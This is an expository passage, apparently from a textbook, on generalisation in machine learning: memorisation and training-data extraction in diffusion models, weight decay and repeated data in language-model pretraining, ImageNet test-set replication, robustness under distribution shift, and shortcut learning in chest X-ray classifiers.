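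Early stopping works because a network learns to produce good new pictures before it learns to copy its training pictures. Earlier studies cited by Urfin and colleagues found that the training time needed for good pictures does not depend on the number of training examples, while the time before copying begins grows in proportion to that number. A larger training set therefore leaves a longer period in which to stop. With early stopping, extra noise draws also improved the pictures, so repetition is useful if training stops before copying begins.

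Choosing the stopping point by the test loss makes the early-stopped networks look slightly better than they are. Picture quality followed a less regular pattern than the loss and still showed double descent in these networks. Urfin and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of generated and real pictures. They conjecture that using this distance to choose the stopping point would remove the peak. Their networks were much smaller than the best current generators, and they fixed the noise draws in advance, whereas ordinary training draws fresh noise each time.

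### Training pictures recovered from image generators

Copying also occurs in full-sized models. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) generated images with Stable Diffusion and Imagen, which make images from text prompts, and used statistical tests to flag likely copies. They recovered near-identical copies of over a hundred training images, including trademarked logos and photographs of identifiable people. They also trained hundreds of diffusion models on CIFAR-10, and these leaked more than twice as much training data as generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator.

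The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that the search used selected prompts and, for Stable Diffusion, generated 500 pictures per prompt. The count is therefore a minimum and does not measure how often ordinary users receive a copy. The survey also reports that pictures with more duplicates in the training set were easier to extract, and that removing duplicates reduced copying. The training-set rule predicts this, because a picture that appears 100 times has 100 times the weight in the average of a picture that appears once.

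Later attacks work on other kinds of diffusion model. *Responsible Diffusion* describes one that recovers training pictures from models that don't take text prompts. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes one that works on models that users have fine-tuned (trained further) on a small collection of their own pictures and then shared online. Defences that rely on careful data selection are impractical here because the user has few pictures to choose from.

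### Weight decay when no text repeats

A language model that uses each text only once trains on new data at every step. If the text is in random order and free of duplicates, the loss on each batch before the update measures risk as fairly as a held-out test does. Each step follows an estimate of the risk's gradient, so training loss and risk stay close.

Language models also train on a lot of text for their size. The "Chinchilla" rule, which many developers use to get the best model from a given amount of computation, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers who want small, cheap models use up to 2,000.

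Developers still apply weight decay in single-pass training, usually at a strength of 0.1. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) reports that it lowers the training loss of language models and makes training more stable. A classical penalty would instead raise the training loss.

In current practice, weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. This keeps the weights smaller, so each update changes them by a larger proportion. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) attributes the benefit of weight decay to these larger relative steps. They speed up learning early in training but also add noise, which hides the benefit until the learning rate falls near the end.

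An experiment in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) supports this account. A model with 1.4 billion parameters was trained with weight decay for only the first 44% of the run. Its final loss was 0.0275 lower than with no weight decay and 0.0264 lower than with the best constant strength tested. (Losses here and below are log losses per token, in natural logarithms.) The whole advantage appeared after the decay had ended, so it is hard to attribute the gain to a restraint on the final model.

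The best weight decay strength also depends on the amount of training text. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that it was above 0.1 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and lower for models trained on more.

### How much a repeated text is worth

Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation spent on training language models quadruples each year. Some languages already have a severe shortage of text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues note in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that a filtered web collection contains only about 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

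They trained over 400 models, with up to about 9 billion parameters, to measure what repetition costs. One of the largest trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion. They fitted a formula in which R epochs over U tokens are worth

U × [1 + 15·(1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15))]

fresh tokens. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 epochs are worth 10.5 times, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16 times.

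In experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, the loss of some models rose partway through training, for example at 44 epochs. Their formula cannot capture this rise, because it allows repeated data to become useless but never harmful. They acknowledged the rise and expected that suitable regularisation could prevent it.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by comparing each repeated run with single-pass runs of the same model. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. In about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check, the loss was higher than after a single pass over the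 same text.

The best number of epochs also depends on model size. On a fixed collection of a billion tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. It hardly changed when the collection grew in proportion to the model. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, so these limits could change with stronger regularisation.

### Stronger weight decay and averaged models

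Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs for each. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. At a learning rate of 0.001 and with no gradient from the loss, a weight decay of 3.2 halves a weight in about 220 steps, while 0.1 takes about 6,900.

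With these settings, loss fell steadily as the models grew. This agrees with the theory of ridge regression, in which larger models also need larger penalties.

Kim and colleagues also trained several models from different random starts and averaged their outputs, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than they predicted for a single model of unlimited size. The table gives their estimates for 200 million tokens. The first row is the best result they found with the usual weight decay, and the other rows are extrapolations to models of unlimited size or number.

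| Recipe | Loss | Tokens the usual recipe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best size found | 3.75 | 200 million |
| Tuned weight decay, one unlimited model | 3.43 | about 460 million |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | not given |
| Unlimited number of unlimited models | 3.17 | about 1 billion |

The last two savings in data, factors of 2.29 and 5.17, depend on curves fitted to a few model sizes, and the factor of 5.17 requires one extrapolation on top of another. Figures from the best models actually trained are more reliable. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters matched the usual recipe trained on 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five such models matched it trained on 3.75 times as much.

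The gain from ensembling resembles a reduction in variance. Averaging K independent predictions divides their variance by K, and the part of the loss that ensembling could remove shrank at about that rate. The best training settings also fit this explanation. When Kim and colleagues planned to average many models, they got better results by training each one for about twice as many epochs with half the weight decay. Each model then overfitted more, but averaging reduces variance but not bias, so a model with low bias and high variance is more useful in an ensemble than on its own.

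An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one model. To reduce this, Kim and colleagues distilled the ensemble into one new model, which they trained on a mix of the original text and text the ensemble had generated. The new model, with 300 million parameters, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size. When the generated text came from a single model of the same size instead of the ensemble, the new model still outperformed the one that generated the text.

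The lower losses came with better scores on three standard question-answering tests, where the best ensemble beat the best model with the usual weight decay by 9 points on average. In another experiment, the researchers further trained an existing model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while one copy trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. None of this gain came from weight decay, and part of it came from smaller training batches, which the 73-billion-token run did not use.

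### Replications in 2026

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens. They followed the tuning method of Kim and colleagues and found that the best weight decay was again far above 0.1. The loss of a 257-million-parameter model fell from 3.88 to 3.42.

They also re-examined a rival approach. Some language models use a form of diffusion, in which training hides random words and the model predicts them. Earlier studies had found that these models do better than ordinary ones on repeated text. With a weight decay of 0.1, Xu and colleagues found the same, with losses of 3.60 and 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so the reported advantage came largely from too little regularisation in the ordinary models. (The figures for diffusion are upper bounds on the true loss.)

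Hiding words still helped a little when they added it to ordinary training as a second regulariser. The loss of their largest model (1.4 billion parameters) fell from 3.347 to 3.317, and they estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also report a 10-point gain on a set of yes-or-no questions, but this is weak evidence because the model trained without hidden words scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

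Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the cost of strong weight decay as well as its benefit. They added a penalty for overfitting to the usual formula for a language model's loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P × (R − 1) × N/U,

where N is the number of parameters, U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of epochs and P is a constant fitted to the data. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. In single-pass training, however, the stronger setting gave a higher loss at every amount of computation.

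Strong weight decay therefore helps only when the text repeats enough. For 250 million tokens, their formula predicted that it would start to help at about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. They used three times that amount to train the model that the formula recommended for each weight decay setting. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was 20.3 with strong weight decay and 23.1 with the usual amount.

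This is how a classical regulariser behaves, so it is evidence against D'Angelo and colleagues' general conclusion that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". Their conclusion fits the evidence much better for nearly single-pass training, which they used in their experiments with language models.

Tuning weight decay separately for every large model is too expensive, so in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that developers could fit to small runs and apply to large ones. In their fitted rule, the best weight decay rises by about 58% when the number of epochs doubles and about 32% when the number of parameters doubles. It falls by about 45% when the amount of distinct text doubles.

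On 100 million tokens, a recipe with fixed weight decay and no ensembling reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations, and its loss rose with more. Adjusting the weight decay and learning rate by the rule lowered the loss, but it eventually rose again at larger budgets. Baron and colleagues suspect that rules fitted to much smaller runs did not hold for models this large or for this many epochs. Only the recipes with ensembling kept improving, and the one that also used the rule reached a loss below 3.20 at 10²⁰ operations.

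Baron and colleagues estimate that training two models instead of one becomes worthwhile at about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations for 100 million tokens. This threshold rises about 80-fold when the amount of text rises tenfold. Below the threshold, extra computation is better used for a larger model or more epochs. Above it, the recommended model size and number of epochs level off, and most of the extra computation goes into training more models. Treating an ensemble as one large model gave poor predictions of its loss, because adding parameters to a model increases overfitting, while adding models to the ensemble reduces it. Curth and colleagues found a similar difference between growing one decision tree and averaging many. Baron and colleagues fitted these rules to collections of at most 400 million tokens, far smaller than those used for the largest language models.

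## The ImageNet test set, collected a second time

A held-out test guarantees a model's accuracy only if nobody chose the model by its test score and the inputs come from the same source as the test images. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether the scores still held. They collected new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

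### New photographs from the old sources

For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original images came from, and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Two of them did the labelling, which students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed each class. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

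Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet (best model) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
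| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best model) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90% on the easier measure that allows five guesses per image. Recht and colleagues equate that loss to about five years of progress in the field.

### Did reuse of the test set cause the drop?

The difference between a model's two scores has three possible sources: an old score inflated by researchers' reuse of the test set, a difference between the two distributions, and chance in which new images were drawn. Chance is too small to explain drops this large.

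To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Researchers developed the later models with more knowledge of earlier test scores, so reusing the test set should have inflated those models' scores most. Accuracy on the new test set would then level off as accuracy on the old one rose. Instead, each extra point on the old test set came with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.11 on the new ImageNet test. The ranking also hardly changed. The best ImageNet model fell to third, and AlexNet stayed in 64th.

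Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are slightly harder and that reuse of the original test set is an unlikely cause of the drop. They suggest that reuse did little harm partly because researchers mostly act on a test score only when it beats the previous best, which limits how much they can learn about the test images. The networks they produce may also be so similar that there are few real alternatives. But the experiment does not rule out that reuse raised all the scores by about the same amount, since the ranking would have stayed the same and later models would still have looked better.

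### A bias in the matching

The ImageNet drop depends heavily on how the researchers chose among correctly labelled pictures. Recht and colleagues recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set when they took the ten pictures per class with the highest selection frequency, and 3.2 points lower when they sampled from all pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7. It was 11.8 points lower on their main test set, which matched the spread of frequencies in the original.

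Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in this matching. Each selection frequency was an estimate from about ten workers, and matching on estimates can go wrong even if every estimate is right on average. They explain why with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If each coin is flipped ten times, a few of the fair coins will show ten heads. These match the trick coins so far, but about half of their later flips will be tails.

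ImageNet's creators had already filtered their pictures for clarity, while the new pool from Flickr contained many unclear ones. A high estimate for a new picture was therefore more likely than one for an ImageNet picture to be due to chance in which workers rated it. In one version of Engstrom and colleagues' simplified model, with ten workers per picture, 29% of the resulting test set is distributed like the unfiltered pool.

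Engstrom and colleagues showed both test sets to 40 new workers per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Engstrom and colleagues then estimated what accuracy would have been if the true frequencies had matched. The average drop in accuracy fell from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. Two simpler corrections left drops of 5.7 and 4.6 points, so the exact figure depends on the method, but under all three the bias accounts for about half of the original drop or more.

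After the correction, the experiment no longer shows that classifiers lose 12 points on nearly identical data, because the new test set was a less faithful copy than its makers believed. The classifiers still lost 12 points on correctly labelled photographs from the same website, because those photographs were less clear examples of their classes. The correction also weakens part of the argument about reuse, since the slope on ImageNet becomes 1.01 ± 0.09, which is no longer clearly above 1. The remaining 3.6 points could include some overfitting to the old test set and some further shift. The CIFAR-10 result is unaffected because that replication did not match on selection frequency.

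### A bound on error under shift

Theory offers an upper limit on how much a model can lose when the distribution changes. The best-known version comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, and covers problems with two classes. The source is the training distribution and the target is the deployment distribution. For every model h in a class of models,

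target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½·d + λ.

The divergence d measures how much the two distributions differ, based on how often models in the class disagree with each other. For any two models, the rate of disagreement on source inputs may differ from the rate on target inputs. The largest such difference, over all pairs of models in the class, is ½·d. Estimating d requires inputs from both distributions but no labels.

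The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the class achieves. If the same input has different correct answers under the two distributions, no model can do well on both, so λ is large.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best single model. On target inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on target inputs. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on source inputs by at most ½·d. On source inputs, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

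The earlier example of a vision model used at night shows how loose the bound can be. A flexible class contains two networks that agree on all day images and disagree on all night images. Their rate of disagreement equals the share of night images, which rises from 5% in training to 50% in deployment, so ½·d is 0.45. With a source error of 3.4%, the bound on the target error is 48.4% even if λ is zero, while the actual error is 16%. If all training images were from the day and all deployment images from the night, ½·d would be 1 and the bound would be at least 100%, which any error rate satisfies.

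The bound has the same difficulty as uniform convergence, because it has to cover every model in the class, including one that fails on exactly the images that have become more common. Computing λ also requires labels from deployment, and with those one could measure the error directly. The bound is more useful for explaining what makes transfer possible than for predicting the error in deployment.

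### A straight line on the right scale

Ordinary test accuracy often predicts accuracy under shift very well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained over 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to convolutional networks and transformers. They tested each model on new data from its training distribution and on data from a shifted one, then plotted one accuracy against the other.

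The points lay closest to a straight line after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the value below which that proportion of a standard normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point is harder to achieve.

For 219 models tested on the new ImageNet pictures, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in transformed accuracy. It accounted for 98.4% on satellite images taken in later years than the training images, where models were scored by their accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world.

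The figures in the table are enough to try this out. Writing z for a transformed accuracy, the line through AlexNet and PNASNet on ImageNet is

z(new) = 0.941 × z(old) − 0.305.

ResNet-152's accuracy of 78.3% on the original test set corresponds to a z of 0.782. The line gives a z of 0.431 for the new test set, which converts back to an accuracy of 66.7%. The measured accuracy was 67.0%.

On the transformed scale, the CIFAR-10 line through random features and PyramidNet has a slope of 1.00, compared with 1.69 for raw accuracies, and both models lose about 0.45. The smaller drop for better models is therefore mostly an effect of the raw scale, where the same transformed loss corresponds to fewer percentage points near 100%. Slightly harder images would produce this pattern, but so would the uniform benefit from reusing the test set that Recht and colleagues could not exclude.

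Changing a model's size, regularisation or training time moved it along the line, as did training on anything from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Under these shifts, techniques that reduce overfitting therefore helped only to the extent that they raised accuracy on unshifted data.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty t, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the function that the probit transform inverts. If difficulty in a test set is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, the classifier's accuracy has a z of

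(s − m)/√(v + 1).

A second test set has its own m and v, but the classifier's skill, s, stays the same. Both transformed accuracies are therefore linear functions of s, and so of each other. The model assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers. Different images might be hard for a classifier trained on different data, and its accuracy could then lie off the line.

### Effective robustness

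If accuracy under shift mostly follows ordinary accuracy, a technique that raises both has not necessarily made a model any less sensitive to the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure how far a model lies above the line. They call this its effective robustness:

accuracy under shift − accuracy that the line predicts from the ordinary test score.

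For a model with 75% accuracy on the original ImageNet test set, the line above predicts 62.9% on the new one. If the model scores 69% there, its effective robustness is about 6 points.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They fitted the line with a logit transform, which has nearly the same effect as the probit. Methods that helped against artificial changes such as added noise or blur usually gave little or no effective robustness to natural shifts, such as new photographs or unusual viewpoints.

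High effective robustness does not always make a model more useful. Some networks are trained on adversarial examples, images with tiny changes chosen to cause errors. These networks averaged 6.7 points above the line on video frames where small movements confuse classifiers. But for one standard architecture, this training lowered accuracy on the frames by an average of 8.5 points, because the networks lost so much ordinary accuracy.

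Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and it did so inconsistently. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, while one trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

### What made CLIP different

In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, which combines an image network and a text network trained to match 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so it needs no training on ImageNet labels.

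*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose 12 points of accuracy on the new ImageNet test set, while CLIP models lose 6. CLIP models also lose less on sketches, artworks and objects in odd positions, and years of earlier work on robustness had produced no comparable improvement.

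Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the training set's size, its distribution, the captions used in training, the phrases used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards matching pairs and penalises mismatched ones. They could easily exclude size because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of the same data moves a model along the line.

To test whether the captions explained CLIP's robustness, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one model on the pictures and this text, as CLIP does, and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with class labels. Both models followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting the captions model from the trained CLIP model's text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

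They also ran the reverse test, keeping varied pictures and removing nearly all the language. They first trained a network on 15 million Flickr pictures without their captions, then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

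Changing the test phrases raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, which mixing in random guesses would also do. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures alone gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution explains almost all of CLIP's robustness. This is the best-supported explanation, but their own models were much less accurate than the original CLIP. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) points out this gap and still treats the cause as an open question.

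Varied training data could help simply by including pictures very similar to the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for such pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images used to train open versions of CLIP. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in a test set of sketches, while the ImageNet training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled LAION images, classifying 35% correctly when LAION had nothing similar and up to 69% when it had duplicates.

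They then removed every LAION picture that was more similar to a test picture than the closest ImageNet training picture was, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall. Close copies therefore explain part of CLIP's success, but most of it must come from other properties of the data. The experiment measured similarity with a CLIP network's features, so it may have missed resemblances that those features don't capture.

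CLIP's small drop also needs careful interpretation, because the size of the drop depends on a model's training distribution. The original ImageNet test set comes from the same distribution as an ordinary classifier's training data and the new one does not, whereas neither comes from CLIP's training distribution. Miller and colleagues isolated this effect by testing ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 images without training them on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was still lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the old one, but the gap was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from the advantage that models gain on the old test set by training on its distribution, an advantage CLIP did not have.

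### Where the line breaks

Under some shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar data does not reliably predict its accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in slides of breast-cancer tissue and tested them on slides from another hospital, which used different staining and imaging. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals had accuracies at the new one ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

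Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also broke the pattern when the noise was independent in every pixel, with the line explaining only 44% of the variation. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the pictures themselves, the line explained 93%. This agrees with a theorem they prove for linear classifiers on normally distributed data. It shows that the line is nearly exact if the shift rescales the data's covariance and moves the class averages in a random direction that is independent of the trained model. The deviation from the line shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

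Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions under which the line reverses, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under shift. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had made the region of the world a clue to the label, and gave each image a wrong label with probability 0.5. Among the networks that fitted every label, accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy under shift were negatively correlated. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and remained positive but weaker when smaller networks, stronger regularisation or early stopping prevented a complete fit to the noisy labels.

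The cause resembles the stored noise in the earlier example of benign overfitting. The real signal cannot account for wrong labels, so the model fits them with nuisance features, which are unrelated to the task. Suppose the real signal gives images of one class a score of 1, and the classifier is right when the total score is positive. To fit the noise, the classifier also puts a weight of 0.05 on each of 100 nuisance features with variance 1. On the training distribution, their contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, so the classifier gets only about 2% of these images wrong.

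Suppose that each nuisance feature moves by 0.5 in deployment. If the directions are random, the score typically changes by about 0.25, and the classifier still gets most images right. If every feature moves against its weight, the score falls by 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the classifier gets almost every image of the class wrong. Sanyal and colleagues prove a precise version of this result. In their simulations with noisy labels, the reversal appeared when the shift was within 45 degrees of the worst direction. Miller and colleagues' assumption of independence excludes this kind of alignment.

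In these simulations, more data made the problem worse because a larger sample contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise. Accuracy on the training distribution rose with sample size while accuracy under shift fell, so a test on held-out data from the training distribution would have shown only the improvement. Preventing a model from fitting noisy labels exactly can therefore be worthwhile even when it does not improve the test score.

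### Vision-language and robot models since 2025

Recent models train on far more varied data than ImageNet classifiers, but they still lose accuracy under some shifts. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP-style models in six fields of use. A language model proposed realistic image corruptions for each field, such as those caused by the field's cameras or surroundings. Robustness varied substantially between models, and the paper recommends testing for the intended field instead of relying on general benchmarks. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of models that answer questions about images, warns that strong results on everyday photographs may not carry over to medical images, charts or screenshots. It adds that benchmarks rarely vary the wording of questions, so they show little about how models handle ordinary paraphrases.

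Effective robustness is harder to measure for such models, because measuring it requires a line fitted to models with a common, known training distribution, and developers often disclose little about their training data. Without that information, a high score on an unusual test set could mean either that the model is robust or that it was trained on similar data.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Small changes could cause large drops in performance, especially changes to the camera position or the robot's starting pose. Rewording the instructions lowered performance less, by 25.3 points on average, but further tests suggested that the models relied on the scene and made little use of the instructions. Models trained on more diverse data were consistently more robust to several kinds of change.

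## Chest X-ray classifiers moved to another hospital

When a hospital adopts a medical classifier developed elsewhere, its patients, scanners and record-keeping all differ from those behind the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how such differences affect performance by training convolutional networks to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays from some hospital systems and testing them on X-rays from others (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*).

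The study used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels also differed in meaning, because a Mount Sinai X-ray was labelled as pneumonia whenever the radiologist's report raised it as a possibility.

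The results are AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
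|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

Zech and colleagues compared each network's performance on new X-rays from its own training hospitals with its performance on X-rays from elsewhere. In three of the five comparisons, the network did significantly worse on the X-rays from elsewhere. The two exceptions were the networks trained on a single hospital's X-rays and tested on Indiana's. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so a moderate drop in performance could have gone undetected.

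The network trained on data from both hospitals had the largest drop, from 0.931 to 0.815, but it still did better in Indiana than either of the others, so pooling the data did not make it worse there. The 0.931 needs explaining, since the same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled test set.

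The pooled score would still have misled a buyer. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network correctly cleared 71% of the pooled patients without pneumonia but only 23% of those in Indiana. Of the Indiana patients it flagged, 1.3% had pneumonia, hardly more than the 1.0% of all patients there who had it.

### How a scanner's marks become a shortcut

A network can use the hospital's pneumonia rate only if the image shows which hospital it came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the source of each X-ray, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average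 about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, of which 300 from A and 10 from B are of patients with pneumonia. At both hospitals, a shadow on the lung appears in 70% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others. The table gives the number with pneumonia in each group.

| | Shadow | No shadow |
|---|---|---|
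| Hospital A's marks | 210 of 350 (60%) | 90 of 650 (14%) |
| Hospital B's marks | 7 of 205 (3.4%) | 3 of 795 (0.4%) |

A patient from A without a shadow is four times as likely to have pneumonia as a patient from B with one. The best ranking for these data therefore puts every patient from A above every patient from B, and uses the shadow only to order patients within each hospital. Its AUC is 0.88, compared with 0.75 for the shadow alone. More X-rays from A and B would lead to the same ranking, which would also score well on held-out X-rays from these hospitals.

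At a third hospital, half the scanners leave marks like A's and half leave marks like B's, for reasons unrelated to disease. The classifier's AUC falls to 0.625 there, below the 0.75 that the shadow alone would still give. The marks are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind, in which relying on such features can improve performance on the training distribution.

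Zech and colleagues tested the mechanism with training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the two rates gave an AUC of 0.849 on the pooled test set and 0.683 in Indiana. The small number of cases makes the Indiana figures uncertain, but performance there did not improve as it did on the pooled test set.

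Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

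### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The groups had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources separated the two classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this setup with 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and negative images from the NIH collection.

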